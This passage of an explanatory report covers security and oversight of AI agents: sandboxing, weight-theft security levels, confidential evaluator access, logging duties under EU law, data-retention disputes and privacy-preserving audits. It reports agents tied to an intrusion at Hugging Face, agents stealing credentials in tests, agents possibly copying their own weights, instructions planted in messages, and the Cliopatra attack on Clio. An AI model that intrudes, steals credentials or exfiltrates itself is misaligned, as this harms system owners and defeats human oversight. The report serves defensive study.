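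2. A separate program holds the passwords and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees them.
3. Each agent can connect only to the outside addresses on its own list.
4. The software marks text from users and tools as untrusted before the model reads it.

Maiti considers marking text the weakest layer, because it relies on the model following the instruction to distrust the marked text. The sandbox adds two to five milliseconds when an agent opens a connection, which is little compared with the half a second to three seconds the model takes to respond.

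An audit of nine machines on 11 March 2026 found four serious problems, which the company fixed the same day. One agent's machine had 12 credentials in its settings, another had an exposed cloud key, and on two machines any program could read a file with the agent's stored passwords. Six machines had nothing worse than low-severity findings. Four medium-severity problems, all involving scattered files of settings or tokens, remained open.

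The audit is weak evidence for the four-layer design, because the company was still adopting it. The newest machines had better logging and some filtering of internet addresses, but no sandbox, no separate program for passwords and no list of permitted addresses for each agent. The paper refers to a 90-day deployment, although the dated steps cover only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March.

Maiti also compares the design with 11 case studies from an earlier experiment on OpenClaw agents and concludes that it directly addresses nine. The comparison was theoretical, and the paper doesn't report repeating the attacks against the finished design. One of the 11 cases was an example of agents helping each other solve a problem, rather than an attack.

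The evaluation was not independent. Maiti is the company's vice president of trust and also runs a security firm, and one of the company's own AI agents carried out the audit. That agent can log in to all nine machines, so an attacker who hijacked it would get the same access. Maiti acknowledges this danger and suggests splitting the job between one system that looks for problems and another that fixes them.

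### Protecting model weights

AI developers also have to protect their model weights from theft. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers how important and how tractable 105 research areas were, including this one. Of the 515 people invited between December 2024 and February 2025, 53 took part, each rating only areas they knew.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a high importance score means that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The survey defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A high tractability score means that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

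| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |

With four raters, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 moves the average by half a point, so small differences in the table mean little. A low tractability score reflects the raters' doubts about how much research $10 million would buy, not whether companies can restrict access today. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger programmes over several years.

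The best-known scale for the security of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Example of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
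| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and strengthening the software employees use to work with the model. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would require years of work and government help.

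Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy it, and at 0.1 megabytes a second, almost four months. Text answers are much smaller, so a limit can leave room for normal use. The limit doesn't stop an employee who carries out a hard drive or has permission to change the limit.

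In May 2025 Anthropic introduced such limits as part of a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls. The standard aims to stop most attackers, including cybercrime groups, but not the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders. RAND's level 3 is similar but also covers insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends different levels for different abilities, such as level 2 for a model that could help someone make biological weapons and level 4 for one that could largely automate AI research. These are targets and don't show which level Google has reached. No outside reviewer appears to have publicly confirmed that any developer has reached level 4 or 5.

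RAND's levels describe people who want to steal a model, but an agent that already works inside a developer's network might try to copy its own weights. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise developers to look for every way an agent could make such copies or run a model unmonitored.

### Evaluators who see more than they can publish

A developer can't publish the details of its defences without helping attackers, so some developers let outside evaluators see confidential information. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

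OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Two of METR's reports show how much redactions can matter. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

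In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. The reason is plausible, but outsiders can't check the estimate or the need for the redactions, so they have to rely on METR's judgement and its freedom to object.

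An evaluator can make this easier by stating whether the redacted evidence would make a reader more or less worried, as METR did for the monitoring examples. A second evaluator with the same access could check the conclusion. But each additional person with access could leak information, and developers would have to weigh the benefit of a second check against RAND's advice to give as few people as possible access to the weights. Much of an evaluator's work requires only internal documents and test results, so developers can often support it without giving access to the weights.

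## Keeping records for oversight and deleting them for privacy

Evaluators and investigators can only examine what an agent did if somebody kept a record of it. Suppose the dinner assistant emails the woman's manager about her appointment at the oncology clinic. To find out why, an investigator needs the prompt, the calendar entry, the messages the assistant read and the email it sent. With these, the investigator can tell whether an attacker caused the leak by planting an instruction in one of the messages or the model made a mistake, which calls for a different fix. But the same records reveal the woman's illness and include her sister's messages and anything else the assistant read that day.

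### Logging duties and erasure rights in the EU

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system usually counts as high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, so the duty wouldn't apply to a dinner assistant. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, but Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the law prescribes no format or fields.

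Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. It doesn't have to include images that led to no match. Omitting these images protects passers-by, but an investigator can't use a log without them to find people the system should have recognised.

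The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 26* puts the same duty on organisations that use the systems.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including the logging duties, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The logging duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one of the standards, on quality management.

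The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers any agent that handles personal data. Organisations may collect only the data they need for a given purpose and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

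Suppose an agent rejects a job applicant, who asks the employer two months later to erase all their data. In 2028 the employer can reply that the AI Act requires it to keep the log for another four months. In December 2026 it can't yet rely on that duty and needs another reason, such as a possible discrimination claim. Each law makes an exception for the other, since the AI Act's six-month retention period is subject to data protection law and the right to erasure doesn't apply to data that must be kept under a legal duty. The most natural reading is that the employer must keep the log but leave out personal data that monitoring doesn't require. No court has yet ruled on this.

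Changes to the GDPR itself are still proposals. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position, described in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They rejected the European Commission's proposed narrower definition of personal data, which could have taken some logs out of the GDPR. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the member states want to make it easier for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests. Talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position.

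### What AI companies promise

The large developers' published terms differ most for private users. The table shows the main terms as of late 2025. Companies revise them often, so customers should check the current version.

| Company | Private users' chats | Business access through an API | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kept until the user deletes them, then removed within 30 days | Removed from logs after 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
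| Anthropic | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise removed within 30 days of deletion | Removed within 30 days | Up to two years for chats flagged as breaking the rules, and seven for their safety scores |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours if the user turns activity storage off | 55 days for abuse monitoring | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

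Some business customers have a zero-retention contract. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the company never logs these customers' prompts or the model's answers. Even under such contracts, Anthropic keeps the results of its automatic safety checks, and OpenAI may keep an image for review if a scan indicates child sexual abuse.

A zero-retention contract applies only to the model provider, so the harness and the mail and calendar services can still keep logs. If the agent harms someone, the provider will have almost no records to give an investigator, who will have to rely on whatever the customer recorded.

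### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

*The New York Times* and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. On 13 May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI (2025) objected in June that the order ignored the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users.

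The order applied to free and paid private accounts, the Team plan and ordinary API customers. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and it did not affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. If a private user deleted a chat about cancer in June 2025, it disappeared from their account, but OpenAI had to keep a copy.

OpenAI's ongoing duty under the preservation order ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on 9 October. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) left two exceptions. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to preserve new output for accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains listed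 by the publishers, wherever the users were. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the stored data.

A separate dispute concerned conversations that OpenAI had kept anyway. On 5 January 2026, a judge upheld orders that OpenAI give the plaintiffs 20 million logs with identifying details removed (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)). OpenAI had drawn them at random from private users' chats between December 2022 and November 2024 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025)). It had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and hand over only those, but the court rejected this (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March 2026, the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York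 Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

OpenAI has tens of billions of such logs, so the 20 million are at most about one in a thousand. Removing names from the logs only partly protects the people who wrote them, as with other free text. OpenAI's policy promised deletion within 30 days unless the law required otherwise, so none of this violated its wording, but few users can have expected the exception to apply to almost everyone at once.

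### Character.AI's archive in bankruptcy

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, often for months, stored every conversation on its servers (TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026)). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale.

*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The chats included sexual exchanges and conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The sale also included internet addresses and some of the most sensitive data, the risk scores that the company had given to flagged users as a safety measure.

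The company's privacy policy included the statement "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company argued that the same policy allowed it to transfer data along with the business. Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose policy prohibits such a transfer needs a privacy ombudsman's review and the court's approval to make one. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official and 39 states asked for an ombudsman in October. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it.

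In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, arguing that nothing in the proposed contract bound the buyer to the old privacy policy or to users' deletion requests. Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The exclusion did not protect adults who had confided in a "therapist". The objections probably helped bring it about, though the company had other reasons to avoid a fight over children's chats.

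In both cases the company had written an exception into its policy or claimed to have one. Encryption and access control would not have helped, because the owner of an archive can always decrypt it and a court can order the owner to do so. Only people whose conversations had been deleted or never stored were safe.

### Recording less, and locking up the rest

Companies can reduce the conflict by recording only metadata, meaning facts about an action without its content. For the clinic email, the log would show that the assistant opened the calendar at 14:02 and sent the manager 900 characters at 14:03. From such a log, a reviewer could spot an unexpected recipient or an agent that sends a thousand emails in a minute, but couldn't tell whether the email mentioned the clinic or whether somebody had planted an instruction. Metadata can also be sensitive, since an entry that reads "booking request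 to oncology clinic" reveals the secret even if the request's text isn't recorded.

If a company needs the content too, it can encrypt it and keep the keys elsewhere:

1. The logging program creates a new random key for each conversation and encrypts the prompts and tool results with it.
2. It stores the encrypted record in the archive and the key in a separate system that different staff run.
3. An investigator who needs the record requests the key and gives a reason. A second person has to approve, and the key system records the request.
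4. On the deletion date the key system destroys the key. Every copy of the record becomes unreadable, including copies in old backups that nobody could easily find and edit.

A thief then has to break into two systems. The arrangement doesn't cover text that an investigator has already decrypted and pasted into a report.

An archive is also poor evidence if the company can quietly change it. Help Net Security raises the case of a regulator who asks, six months later, for proof that nobody altered an agent's log. A tamper-evident log provides this by means of a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. Each entry's hash includes the one before it:

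hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If an employee edits entry 500 in the log, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every later entry. The employee could recompute them all, so the company gives the newest hash to an outsider every day. The hashes in a rewritten log then won't match the ones the outsider holds.

Checking the whole chain is slow, so large systems arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash combines the two below it. A tree with a million entries has 20 levels, and an auditor who holds the top hash can confirm one entry using 20 other hashes. Web browsers have relied on such public logs for years to expose false website certificates.

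A company can delete data without breaking the hash chain if the program computes each hash from the encrypted record. The company can then destroy the key, or even the record, and keep the hash, so an auditor can still see that an entry existed and when. However, a tamper-evident log can't reveal an event that the company never logged.

### When to delete

With timed deletion, software automatically deletes records after a set period. If a company stores a million conversations a day, a thief could steal 30 million under a 30-day limit and about 180 million under a six-month limit.

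The intrusion at Hugging Face shows how a short retention limit can delete records that investigators need. OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion after an alert on 19 July 2026. A seven-day limit would already have deleted the records from before 12 July, including those from the first day of the break-in. A 30-day limit would have kept the records of the whole break-in but not those of the first warning, the messages between agents that staff had noticed around 26 May, 54 days before the alert.

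A company can keep full content for a month and metadata for a year, and suspend deletion of the relevant records as soon as it suspects an incident. This preserves the records only if someone suspects the incident before their scheduled deletion.

### Clio

Some questions about safety concern many users at once, such as whether people have started using an agent for fraud. In December 2024 Anthropic published Clio, a system that answers such questions without staff reading conversations:

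1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together, and sorts them into groups.
3. A model writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify someone.

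To measure Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations change topic more often than artificial ones, so Clio may be less accurate on them. Anthropic also had a model score the text for private information after each step and found very little in the final descriptions. Because the scoring model was also a language model, it could have missed the same kinds of clue as the model that wrote the descriptions.

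Clio exposed a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked harmful. Anthropic has to identify such accounts to close them, so it lets a few authorised employees trace suspicious groups of conversations back to accounts. Used this way, Clio reduces the number of conversations people read, but the company still has to store them.

Clio can't explain the clinic email, because step 4 removes a single strange event among millions. Anthropic addressed part of this problem in 2025 with a related method for agents that operate a computer. One model summarises each session, and another summarises the summaries. Reviewers can then notice a click farm whose individual steps look harmless, and open the sessions involved.

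Minimum group sizes also protect privacy less than they appear to, because an attacker can fill a group with invented conversations. In 2026 Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Peter Kairouz demonstrated this with an attack called Cliopatra. They planted chats designed to be grouped with an artificial patient's chat. Knowing only the patient's basic demographics and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from the output in more than a third of cases. The final check by a model often missed the leak. The attack requires some knowledge of the target and access to the descriptions, which Anthropic mostly keeps internal.

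Urania, which Google researchers published in 2025, replaces these rules of thumb with differential privacy. It adds noise when it forms the groups and when it picks keywords for each one, and a model then writes the description from the keywords alone. The privacy guarantee holds however many fake chats an attacker adds. The noise also hides rare topics, including rare kinds of misuse.

### Proving a fact without showing the data

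An outsider may want to check a company's claim about its logs, for example that its agents caused 12 security incidents in a quarter, without seeing which customers were involved. Cryptographic commitments make this possible. For each customer's count x, the company picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = gˣ × hʳ (mod p)

where g, h and p are fixed public numbers. C reveals nothing about x, because for every possible x there is an r that gives the same C. Suppose three customers had 4, 7 and 1 incidents. An auditor multiplies the three published values and gets

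C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g¹² × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) (mod p)

The company then reveals only the total, 12, and the sum of the random numbers. If they fit the product, the total is right, and the auditor still doesn't know any customer's count.

To change a count afterwards, the company would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. Many systems use elliptic curves for this, and Valsorda suspects that AI companies have found a way to weaken them. A company that had such a method could fake the total, but the individual counts would stay hidden.

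Zero-knowledge proofs extend the idea to almost any statement about committed data, such as "no agent contacted an address outside the permitted list". They are slow for large computations. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output. Checking a list of addresses is far simpler and would take much less time.

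Pilots so far have mostly used simpler methods. Under the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online, outside researchers studied recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion with software from the non-profit OpenMined. A researcher wrote a program using invented data in the same format as the real data, the company reviewed the program and ran it on the real data, and the researcher received only the result. OpenMined has also worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on a test inside a trusted execution environment, where the evaluator didn't see the model and the developer didn't see the questions. The test used a small public model in place of Claude, so it showed that the procedure works but not that it is practical for a leading model.

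All of these methods check statements about the data that a company supplies. A company that left an incident out of its log can still produce a mathematically valid proof that the log doesn't contain it. These methods also can't prove that data was deleted, since a proof about one archive doesn't rule out a copy somewhere else.

### How much to keep

The case for fuller records rests on the incidents of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute could reconstruct what their agents had done only because they had detailed transcripts. Alan Chan and colleagues argued in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that activity logs would help trace harm back to an agent, and that high-stakes uses justify more detailed logs. Agents also act faster than people can watch, so people often first learn what an agent did from the record.

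Critics of large archives can point to the 20 million ChatGPT logs, Character.AI and ordinary carelessness. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek had probably collected the logs for routine maintenance.

The evidence for keeping records and the evidence for deleting them come largely from different kinds of data. The transcripts used to solve the incidents of 2026 came from tests, which contain few private facts apart from credentials that agents steal. Developers can keep test transcripts for years at little risk to the public. The archives that exposed people consisted of private conversations, most of which involved no agent and no harmful action. Companies could delete such conversations within weeks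 with little loss to safety.

It is hard to decide how long to keep the logs of agents that act on real people's accounts, because the logs are useful to investigators but contain intimate details. The number of people exposed grows in proportion to the time limit, while each extra month helps to solve fewer incidents, provided that most come to light early. No company has published how long its incidents went unnoticed, so nobody can say whether 30 days or six months is the better limit. Until companies publish this, a reasonable rule is to keep full records of actions that change something outside the conversation, such as payments, deletions and messages, and to encrypt them under separate keys. Records of what the agent only read can be deleted much sooner. If the agent had sent an email, an investigator who arrived after that deletion would still have the email and its recipient, but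 perhaps not the message that prompted it.
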